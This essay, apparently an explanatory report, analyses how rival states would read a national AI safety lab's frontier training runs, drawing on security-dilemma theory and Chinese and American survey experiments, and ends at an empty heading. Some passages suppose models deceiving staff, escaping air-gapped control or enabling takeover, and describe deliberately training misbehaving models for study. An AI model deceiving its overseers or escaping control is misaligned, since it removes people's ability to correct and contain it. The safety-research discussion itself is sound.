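# How rival states would read a national AI safety lab's frontier training runs

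## What a government AI safety lab would train, and why rivals would watch it

A government AI safety lab is a state-run or state-funded body that trains its own artificial intelligence models to make AI safe. Its staff would build advanced models under controlled conditions and study how they fail, ideally before companies sell similar ones. American writers have proposed versions of this kind of lab since 2023, but no government has yet run one at the frontier, meaning with models about as capable as the best that exist at the time.

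Most of the proposals concern the United States, whose main rival in AI is China. They raise a problem of foreign relations as well as engineering, because the lab would buy the same chips and build the same data centers as a state trying to win an AI race. The open questions are what a rival would see of the lab, what it would conclude about the lab's purpose, and whether it would carry on as before or spend more on its own AI, develop it more urgently and cut its safety checks. The same questions would arise if Beijing built the lab and Washington watched. Because there is no such lab to observe, all the evidence on these questions is indirect.

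### Frontier models and training runs

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Chips process an enormous amount of text and other data. At each step, the program compares the model's prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages reward the model for doing tasks well. The whole process uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. People in the field call the chips and processing power "compute" and measure the size of a run by counting arithmetic operations.

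One well-known yardstick for large training runs is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to notify the government of plans to train models above that line (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The time needed to reach 10²⁶ depends on the size of the cluster. A fair estimate for the Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 would need about six months, and the 200,000 chips of xAI's Colossus cluster would need about two weeks. A cluster of 512 chips would need more than fifteen years. These cluster sizes come from the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which treats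 512 chips as ample for testing models. Frontier training therefore requires a very large installation, and a testing center would not do it by accident.

Companies seldom disclose what a single training run costs, so firm prices for late 2026 are hard to find. In 2023 the upper estimate for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was $200 million. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that models might cost as much as $100 billion to train by 2027. That projection may well prove too high, but a tenth of it would still be fifty times the GPT-4 estimate. A state that wanted to work at the frontier now would probably have to spend billions of dollars, including the cost of chips.

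Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Researchers still use "superintelligence" in this sense, but the American government now uses it more broadly. At the end of September 2026 Trump said that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). By November the federal government had adopted the new term for AI in general, although some experts call it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). A foreign analyst who sees "super intelligence" in the title of an American office now has to work out whether it means AI far more capable than people or any kind of AI.

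### Why safety researchers want frontier models

The usual argument for having a safety lab train large models is that their abilities are hard to predict. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that nobody understands well how performance depends on training compute. A researcher who studies only small models may therefore never see the behavior that matters. Some dangers could also arise before release, while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Researchers also have to try safety methods on larger models to find out whether they still work. If a method for reducing deception keeps working as models grow, that is evidence that controlling much smarter systems will be fairly easy.

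Few researchers outside the companies can examine a large model without restrictions, which also holds back interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond gives the example of OpenAI using GPT-4 to write explanations for every neuron, or basic unit, of its much older model GPT-2. Only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got an explanation that accounted for at least 80 percent of what the neuron did. The technique also needs a stronger model to explain a weaker one, so it always lags behind the frontier.

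None of this quite shows that a government must train models itself. A state could demand access to a company's model and test that, which would take 128 to 512 chips, according to the memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The case for state training runs rests on experiments in which the researcher must control the training, such as building a model that is easier to understand but less efficient, or one that is deliberately bad. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for either.

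### Hammond's "Manhattan Project for AI Safety"

Hammond's post, which expands on an essay he wrote for Politico the week before, is still the clearest statement of the idea. He wanted the US government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some that it had reason to think were dangerous. He thought this was the only way to learn what such models could do years before companies found them worth building.

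The runs would take place in government-owned data centers that were air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, so that a model could not escape onto the internet. Some sites would be top secret. Hammond suggested that the Department of Energy, or possibly another civilian agency, oversee the work. The leaders of the top AI companies would have to take part, disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety tiers like those biological laboratories use. Low-risk work could continue undisturbed. Companies building models somewhat stronger than GPT-4 would submit to outside audits and keep the weights private. The riskiest training runs could happen only in the government's secured data centers. There, researchers would push models to their limits to see whether deceptiveness or power-seeking emerged, and would deliberately train some models to misbehave. Hammond thought this work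 too risky for a private firm.

He acknowledged that such a project might leap straight to a superintelligence, but he preferred to run that risk under controlled conditions, where staff might catch a hostile AI in the act. If the problem turned out to be as hard as the pessimists believe, the project would at least provide solid grounds for shutting everything down. But Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a different kind of project, warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape control before its training was complete, and that losing control of an AI smarter than its makers would be irreversible.

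Hammond also wanted the program to offer a cloud platform on which agencies would train advanced models for the government's own use, which fits the safety label poorly. He wanted to keep sensitive data private and to hedge against corporate power. A foreign intelligence service could correctly conclude from the plan that the safety lab would also be the state's AI supplier. Hammond hoped that the American framework would eventually lead to an international one, as the International Atomic Energy Agency had its origins in a 1946 report that grew out of the Manhattan Project. But his post does not consider how China would interpret the project in the meantime.

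Hammond estimated that "several billion dollars" would put the government far ahead of industry, and compared that with the $24 billion, in today's money, that the original Manhattan Project cost. This part of his argument is weaker after three years of growth in private spending. Several billion dollars might now only put the government level with the companies, and getting far ahead of them would take a budget too large for any rival to overlook.

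Washington has not built the lab, though later proposals kept parts of it. The 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposed a secure, air-gapped facility for testing models rather than training frontier ones, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up. A second proposal from the Federation, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, calls for a federally funded laboratory under the Commerce Department that would identify security risks and help the United States lead in international standards and enforce export controls. The Energy Department now has a large AI program, the Genesis Mission, but its purpose is scientific discovery. Instead of building the lab, the government has expanded classified testing.

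### The nearest existing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, which Britain founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute with an initial £100 million, mainly tests models that companies have built. It has also tested a model before release jointly with its American counterpart, according to a news item from NIST, the US standards agency. The closest it comes to training models is a project for outside researchers, partly funded by Canada's AI safety institute. Participants can get grants and computing resources to train and run models, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The grants, at under $2 million, are far too small to pay for a frontier run.

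The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, after Trump's announcement on terminology, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems. It trains no frontier models and had a budget of $10 million a year in mid-2025.

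Even so, its recent history matters to how a safety lab might look from abroad, because over 2026 the testing moved toward the security services and out of public view. In May the center agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments before release, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). By then, according to NIST, the center's national security taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a secret process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based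 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for its lack of outside validation.

According to reports the same month, the center had orders to stop publishing its test results. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd urged the White House to let publication continue where possible, partly because the center had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security flaws in those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He therefore valued it partly as a participant in the contest with China. By November the center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. However, NIST still lists draft guidance from the center, including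 one document open for comment until February 2027.

Canada has come closest to paying for a lab that builds AI systems. LawZero is a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched in June 2025. In February 2026 Ottawa had gone no further than a letter of intent, but in September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the lab (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). LawZero's product, "Scientist AI", would monitor other AI systems and put guardrails on them. By design it will have neither memory nor goals of its own, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026). LawZero's founders chose a non-profit form to insulate it from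 market and government pressure. Yet Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, used the language of national competition when he welcomed the grant as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". This alarms few people because Canada and Germany are not contenders for AI supremacy, but the same statement would get more scrutiny if it came from Washington or Beijing.

### The program to acquire AGI

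In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of relations with China, proposed a different program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Its stated goal was "racing to and acquiring" AGI, not safety.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes what a responsible government AGI program would contain. The government would bring AGI development into a single project under its direct control. A safety and alignment team would pursue many research agendas at once, a board of technical experts could block new training runs, and staff at every level could trigger a pause. A geopolitics division would track adversaries' progress. A careful AGI program would therefore employ many safety researchers, and Hammond's safety lab would own some of the most powerful models in the world. A rival looking at the buildings, chip orders, power supply and recruits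 would have trouble telling the two apart.

The two programs differ in what would count as success. Hammond's lab would have succeeded if it proved that more powerful models could not be made safe and the government stopped building them. For a program of the kind the commission wanted, the same finding would be a defeat, though Hastings-Woodhouse urges its leaders to keep open the option of giving up. Rivals could not see this difference in satellite images, because it lies in what officials would do with a result they do not yet have. Those officials' intentions would not bind their successors either. Once a run is finished, the weights are a capable model whatever the reason for training it, and a later government could use a model built for research on deception for other purposes.

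Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Martell, a former head of AI at the Pentagon, think presentation matters a good deal. They also want an American AGI program, but one modeled on Apollo, the public and civilian moon program. They argue that a secret, militarized effort could set off the race with China that the United States wants to avoid. Hammond's design falls between these two models. Its overseer, the Energy Department, is civilian but also makes America's nuclear warheads, and some of the sites would be top secret. Much of that secrecy has a sound safety rationale, since the air gap would contain a dangerous model and protect its weights from theft. But it would also prevent foreigners from checking what the model was for. Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety can leave other states less safe, and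 they respond in kind.

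## The security dilemma and whether a safety lab can be told from an AGI program

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from anarchy, which in international relations means only that no authority stands above the states. Groups in this condition have to worry about attack, so they acquire power to protect themselves. Their neighbors then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the competition continues even if no one wants to conquer anybody.

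The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he argued that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians looking back often find that each side was partly right and that a terrible predicament had set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would overcome their suspicion of each other. Herz disagreed, according to *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, a study of Herz's thought.

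Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace the difference between Herz's and Butterfield's accounts to what each thought caused the fear. Herz attributed it to the absence of a world government, and Butterfield to people's inability to see how threatening their own peaceful intentions look to others. Butterfield's version fits the safety lab fairly well. The officials who funded an American lab would know why they wanted it, and could easily forget that officials in Beijing couldn't directly observe their intentions.

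Booth and Wheeler also divide the problem into two decisions. A government has to interpret what the other side is doing and then choose a response. If it meets a harmless program with hostility, both sides may end up less secure, and if it trusts a hostile program, it may expose itself to coercion. Their example of a contested interpretation is the George W. Bush administration's planned missile shield, which the administration presented as protection against Iran and North Korea. Critics in Russia and China pointed out that a shield also helps an attacker, because the United States could strike first and then stop whatever missiles survived.

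### Two variables and four situations

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked when this problem is severe and when it is mild. One of his examples is Britain before the First World War, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Such a navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever the British intended.

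One of his variables is the balance between offense and defense. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance depends partly on cost. If a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of offense, each reaction in an arms race is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the race tapers off. The balance also depends on timing, since a state that gains by striking first has a reason to do so in a crisis.

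Jervis's other variable is distinguishability, or how well an outsider can tell a defensive program from an offensive one by observing it. A line of forts, for example, cannot occupy a neighbor's land, while mobile heavy artillery is especially useful for breaking forts. When outsiders can tell the difference, peaceful states can recognize one another, and the weapons an aggressor buys give others warning. Jervis thought distinguishability mattered more than the offense-defense balance, because an advantage for the defense only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces nearly abolishes it.

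Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars disagreed over whether offensive weapons could be told from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons clearly belonged on one side or the other, even if no exact line could be drawn. Jervis leaned toward Simon's view but granted that many cases allow no judgment at all. His variables combine into four situations.

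| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | A security dilemma, but a milder one. States can react slowly and with restraint. |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can wait for warning, if they watch closely. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

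He found no perfect example of the doubly dangerous case, though Europe before 1914 came close. He thought most of history belonged in the milder case beside it. He imagined a doubly stable world as two nuclear powers that relied on missiles in submarines and could not find each other's submarines. Neither side's missiles would threaten the other's, so each could build as many as it liked without alarming the other.

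### What an outsider could observe

It is hard to think of an AI model that is clearly defensive in the way a fort is. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has visible infrastructure in a narrow niche. They argue that military and civilian AI are deeply entangled and often work identically, so inspectors could tell them apart only by intruding on a state's military and economic secrets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

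The table below lists the lab's features one by one. Neither a sincere safety lab nor a disguised AGI program exists yet, so the entries are inferences from what each would need.

| Feature | Sincere safety lab | Disguised AGI program | Could an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training run | Some frontier-scale runs, many smaller ones on deliberately flawed or unusually transparent models | Frontier-scale runs, each larger than the last | Roughly, from chips and power; not how the lab divides its compute among runs |
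| Chip purchases | Enough to keep level with the frontier | Enough to pass it | Mostly, through suppliers; less so for chips made at home |
| Power use | High during runs, lower between them | High all the time, because finished models also do work for the program | The size of the site, yes; what the power is for, no |
| Staff | Safety researchers, plus engineers who can train large models | The same engineers, and probably many safety researchers | Partly, from job advertisements and past careers |
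| Host agency | Probably a civilian science or standards body | A defense or intelligence agency, or a civilian one as cover | The name, yes; who gives the orders and gets the models, no |
| Secrecy | Weights and dangerous findings | Weights, methods, budget and aims | That there are secrets, but not what they are |
| Publications | Safety methods that rivals could use, and reports of failure | Little, or a harmless selection | What appears, but not what staff hold back |
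| Deployment | None outside the lab | Military or intelligence use, or use in further AI research | A public release, yes; internal use, hardly ever |
| Benchmark results | Reports of dangerous abilities and failed controls | High scores for prestige, or silence | Only what the lab releases, with no way to check it |

A safety lab that trains frontier models would share with an AGI program most of the features that are easiest to see from abroad. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a training lab with 200,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts before cooling, while the 512 that would be ample for a testing center would need about a third of a megawatt. A foreign analyst could therefore easily tell a testing center from a training lab, but power consumption would not show whether the training lab was studying deception in AI models or trying to reach AGI first.

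A rival might learn more from the lab's growth over several years. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack, and asked why it wanted more weapons. A rival might ask the same of a lab that kept buying chips, but a safety lab has no obvious point at which it has enough. To study each generation of models before companies sell it, the lab has to grow as fast as the industry, and Hammond wanted his lab to go far beyond the industry.

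The same training run could look more suspicious at a state lab than at Google because the lab has no commercial product. Jervis observed that governments are more alarmed by a foreign transport project when it has no commercial value, because only military reasons for it remain. A company obviously trains a model to sell it, but an observer who doubts a state lab's safety purpose has no similarly innocent explanation for its runs.

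Publications are probably the best evidence in the table. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so every state has a reason to share solutions. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If a lab regularly gave away similar safety methods, a rival could use and check them. But a program with a second, hidden purpose could easily publish the same papers, so they would be better evidence that the lab does safety work than that it does nothing else.

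### Precautions that resemble a weapons program

Several rows of the table are harder to interpret because a safety lab's precautions can make it look like a weapons program. An air gap that contains a dangerous model also shuts out foreign observers, and a weapons program would want one too, to protect its weights from theft.

Secrecy can itself look offensive. Jervis held that weapons whose effect depends on surprise are almost always offensive, and he saw the same principle behind national bans on carrying concealed weapons. A frontier model that nobody abroad knows about would be very useful for a surprise cyberattack, though its keepers might be hiding it only because it is dangerous. Concealment also protects a site from attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists hiding and hardening AGI facilities among the ways to deter a strike on them. A lab that feared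 sabotage would do both, which would make it look more like a military site.

To test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid, experts have to try hard to make it use them, often with its safeguards switched off. If they succeed, they have a record of which attacks work, which a weapons program's staff would also want. In some of Hammond's experiments, his researchers would go further and train models to misbehave on purpose.

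Jervis described a close parallel in anti-submarine warfare. A country that relies on missile submarines has a defensive reason to study how to hunt submarines, because otherwise it cannot know whether its own are safe. But an aggressor would also need to hunt submarines before a first strike, so a state that wanted to reassure its rival could give up the research. He suspected that this would be hard, because leaders who know they would never exploit such an ability tend to assume that the other side knows it too.

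The parallel understates the lab's problem in one way. A navy can study sonar without acquiring a fleet that could sink the enemy's submarines, but a lab that trains a dangerous model to study it still has that model afterward. The lab could remove its air gap or let outsiders in to look more innocent, but this would make it a worse safety lab and make it easier for foreign spies, including the rival's own, to steal the weights.

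### The belief that the first to superintelligence would dominate

This ambiguity matters more when a rival thinks it would lose more by guessing wrong. For Jervis, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not. States that can survive being cheated can wait for better evidence. His example was the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

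People now make the same argument about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, set out the reasoning. AI systems could speed up AI research, including chip design, and each generation could then build a better one faster. A small lead might become a huge one before anyone could respond. The leader might then cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by building a missile defense that lets nothing through. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world.

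If that is right, a government training lab falls into Jervis's doubly dangerous case, because outsiders cannot tell what it is for and whoever moves first gains an overwhelming advantage. Jervis noted that leaders who expect wars to be quick and decisive cannot wait for clear proof of what the other side is building, and become quicker to read ambiguous evidence as hostile. A Chinese government that believed in this first-mover advantage might accelerate its own AI development even if it thought the American lab was probably sincere, because being wrong would be catastrophic.

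Beijing might accelerate its own program even if it were certain of the lab's sincerity. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race ahead partly for the sake of safety. He wrote that a healthy lead could be "cashed in" for extra work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and that Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Under a plan like this, the United States would pursue safety and dominance together. Beijing could therefore have proof that the lab's researchers cared about safety and still know little about what Washington meant to do with the lead.

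There are good reasons to doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not give anyone a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Such a strike would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse realistically, and the defender could respond with cheap countermeasures such as decoys, random movement and other means of delivery. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Other skeptics cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. If the skeptics are right, coming second might be harmful but would not be fatal. The lab would then be in the milder situation, where outsiders still cannot tell what it is for but can safely wait and see.

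That view would calm a rival's leaders only if they shared it. Mueller makes this point about AGI, and 1914 is the standard illustration. Bismarck's wars had been short, cheap and decisive, so European leaders expected the next one to be the same and planned to strike first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches and left the enemy's territory alone. He even thought the Europe of those years would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood the technology they had.

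President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think that China, at least in public, is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that most of the talk of a race comes from Americans. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would ease tensions. In the 1970s Jervis thought that foreign beliefs about whether nuclear superiority mattered came largely from the American debate. If AI works the same way, American speeches about winning would do more to make rivals fear an American lab than anything visible at the site.

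A rival might fear loss of control as well as domination. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence might escape its makers, in which case no state would win. A rival that took this seriously would have reason to hope the lab succeeded, but also reason to object to its existence, even if it fully believed the lab's purpose was safety. A site where staff train models to be deceptive is a hazard to other countries even if everyone working there is honest, much as a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses is a hazard to its neighbors.

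### Leading powers and middle powers

A national safety lab would worry rival states less if Canada built it than if the United States did. According to Jervis, a state that becomes very secure by being much stronger than others alarms them, because its security gives it a base from which to exploit them. *The Security Curve and International Politics* quotes a similar observation by the theorist Kenneth Waltz, that too much weakness may invite attack but too much strength may lead other states to arm and combine against the dominant one. More power makes a state safer up to some point, beyond which the reactions of others make it less safe. The United States already has many of the strongest AI companies, and a state lab would add to a lead that others already resent.

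Even if LawZero, which Canada and Germany fund, were secretly an AGI program, it would almost certainly be a losing one, so a Chinese analyst has little need to determine whether its safety mission is sincere. But Canada and Germany are American allies, and Beijing could reasonably suppose that whatever LawZero learned would reach Washington. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, in which case a middle power's lab might need watching too.

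How threatening a lab looks depends as much on the observer's position as on the builder's. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because the sea gave it time. Austria had strong neighbors on every side and would already have been in serious danger by the time an aggressor showed its intentions. A government whose companies trail in AI is in something like Austria's position when it judges the leader's lab. The leader has more time, although it has its own reason to worry about a challenger. Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta, an explanation Booth and Wheeler treat as an early account of the security dilemma.

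### Real ambitions and justified uncertainty

Some states act from ambition rather than fear, which the discussion so far has left out. The political scientist Randall Schweller raised this objection in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. He thought theorists had lost sight of revisionist states, which want to change the existing order in their own favor. Such states often join the stronger side because they hope to share the gains. A scholar who explains every arms race by mutual fear will miss the cases in which one side is planning to take something.

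The objection has force here because neither great power hides its ambitions in AI. The Trump administration says that it wants "global AI dominance", so a Chinese official who assumed that an American state lab would serve that aim would be taking the American government at its word. An American official might draw a similar conclusion about Beijing from Chinese statements. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) explains why it matters whether a rival is greedy or only insecure. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military advantages and showing resolve, but doing this to a state that is only insecure can make it more dangerous.

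Jervis thought some suspicion was justified. He wrote that the British were half right about the German fleet before 1914, because Germany did build it as a weapon against Britain, but they overlooked how their own navy looked from Berlin. Twenty years later, Britain and France took that lesson too far. They were so wary of provoking a Germany that might be harmless that they were slow to react to the threat from Hitler.

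Misperception, which is a wrong belief about another state's intentions or abilities, differs from uncertainty that the facts justify. A rival that understood a safety lab perfectly would still be justified in being uncertain about it, because a later government could put the models to other uses. Jervis made the same point about American plans for limited nuclear strikes in the 1970s. Even if Moscow trusted the government of the day not to exploit them, it had no guarantee about later ones. The political scientist Barry Posen, quoted by Booth and Wheeler, concluded from such situations that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". That seems too strong, since a government that followed this rule consistently would never trust another government, and governments do make treaties.

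An analyst in Beijing who reported that the lab's air gap proved a military purpose would be going beyond the evidence, because a sincere safety lab would have one too. Another analyst might correctly report that nobody could tell what the lab was for, and that a wrong guess might have very serious consequences. Either report could lead a government to order more chips, so clearing up every misunderstanding about the lab would not be enough to prevent acceleration.

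In the collection of papers on the AGI race, Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty is the main danger in the years before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, thinks speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. A secret safety lab would add to the uncertainty, and a rival that hurried to respond might cut those corners. The state building the lab may not foresee either effect, since states usually underestimate how much they threaten others.

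## How governments misread each other, and the experiments that test it

In 1976, two years before his article on the security dilemma, Jervis published *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, a book about the mistakes leaders make when they judge one another. He had sketched the argument in a 1968 article, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, which starts from the premise that a government must form an image of other states and their intentions to predict what they will do. A security dilemma can arise without anyone being mistaken, but Jervis thought mistakes were common and that leaders usually erred by seeing other states as more hostile than they were.

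One such mistake is to see another government's behavior as more "centralized, planned and coordinated" than it is. People prefer one simple cause to many small ones, so they fit unrelated events into a pattern. They also exaggerate their own place in other governments' plans, so a decision made for domestic reasons looks aimed at them. If the US Energy Department began a training run in the same month that the Pentagon bought new AI tools and a senator called for American dominance, an analyst in Beijing might report a single plan instead of three unconnected decisions. Some Chinese writers make this assumption about Stargate, the private data center venture that Trump announced at the White House in 2025.

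Jervis also argued that people fit new facts to the image they already hold. He thought this was sometimes rational, since a well-founded belief should affect how one reads ambiguous evidence. The resulting errors are hardest to correct when the observer has no suitable category. China in the 19th century had no category for the Western powers, whereas Britain in the 1930s knew of expansionist states and only had to learn that Hitler's Germany was one. No government has yet run a frontier lab for safety, so foreign officials who heard of such a lab's first training run would probably class it with the nearest thing they knew, the Manhattan Project, which is also the name Hammond gave his proposal.

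People who have worked on a plan for a long time find it clear and assume that others do too. Bet On It's *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, who say that leaders who think their good intentions are obvious "underestimate the need to reassure the other side", which then sees more hostility than there is. For example, American officials who had argued for two years over the lab's safety charter might announce a huge training run in a short press release, and take offense when Beijing asked what it was for.

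Finally, when a rival does what a government wants, the government tends to credit its own pressure, so the rival's restraint earns it no trust. If a Chinese safety lab called off a training run because its model had started deceiving the staff, American officials might conclude that their export controls on chips were working, and tighten them. They would have misread one of the few acts that could distinguish a sincere safety lab from an AGI program.

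### Parallel experiments in China and the United States

Jervis drew his evidence largely from diplomatic history, where it is hard to know what would have happened if a leader had seen things differently. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different questions or stories and comparing their answers. The most relevant is *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (*World Politics*, 2024), for which Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching experiments on members of the public in China and the United States in 2016. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes what they found.

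Chinese and American respondents read about military confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one around Hawaii. Both groups attributed defensive motives to their own side and offensive motives to the other, as the theory of the security dilemma predicts. However, Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese intentions.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek also tested a common remedy by asking some respondents to consider the rival's perceptions before giving their own views. This worked roughly as hoped among Americans, who became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. Chinese respondents instead took American de-escalation as a sign of weakness and became more inclined to escalate. According to Abbe, the exercise strengthened their existing tendency to read American actions as signals of resolve rather than trust. People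 who imagine the view from Washington rely on their own idea of Washington, so the exercise may not help if they already see it as hostile.

Asking Chinese officials to put themselves in the place of the lab's directors could therefore backfire. But the experiment is a decade old, and its American results may be out of date. The share of Americans who called China an enemy reached 42 percent in 2024, and although opinion has softened since, 71 percent still viewed China unfavorably in 2026. Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond more like the Chinese respondents did.

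The scenarios also differ from a training run because a warship's purpose is clear, while a training run's purpose is ambiguous and most people have no settled view about it. That ambiguity could make a lab less alarming than a naval patrol, but it could also make people rely more on their image of the country that built the lab, because they would have less other information. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

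*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking* (Bell and Quek, 2025) comes closer to the lab's problem because one of the remedies it tests is Jervis's distinguishability, the difference between offensive and defensive forces. Bell and Quek ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about things that theorists expect to calm fears, including that difference, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. This is a bad sign for a government that hopes to reassure a rival by explaining that its lab is defensive. The result is less informative about inspections, because reminding people that offensive and defensive weapons can differ is much weaker than letting them see which kind a rival has.

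Other experiments suggest that taking the rival's perspective helps or hurts depending on the relationship. Abbe describes a study in which students in China's Zhejiang province played a game about dividing money. Considering their partner's point of view led them to send more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In a Canadian simulation of an arms race, by contrast, pairs of players who both took the other's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes, but they negotiated face to face. Someone answering a questionnaire about a foreign navy has nobody to correct a wrong guess, and officials who only read reports about a closed laboratory would have much the same problem.

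People often guess wrong about what others fear, even when they sincerely try to understand. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, surveyed 839 people in the United States about climate change and illegal immigration. Half explained why they found one of these issues dangerous, and the other half guessed why worried people did. Those who shared the worry guessed fairly well. Those who did not share it hit the plausible range less often than random answers would have, although their misses landed closer than random ones. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first made no significant difference. The two groups lived in the same country and had no reason to deceive each other. An American official who regards superintelligence as science fiction would probably do no better at guessing why a Chinese official feared an American lab.

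Builders also misjudge how their own signals look to others. In experiments published in 2016 and summarized on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Quek randomly made some players more resolute. Those players were more willing to pay to show their resolve, but the players who received the signals did not give way as the senders expected. These signals were meant to deter, but if senders misjudge reassuring signals in the same way, a government that gave up commercial income to keep its lab purely scientific might get little of the credit it expected.

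### Discounting what comes from the other side

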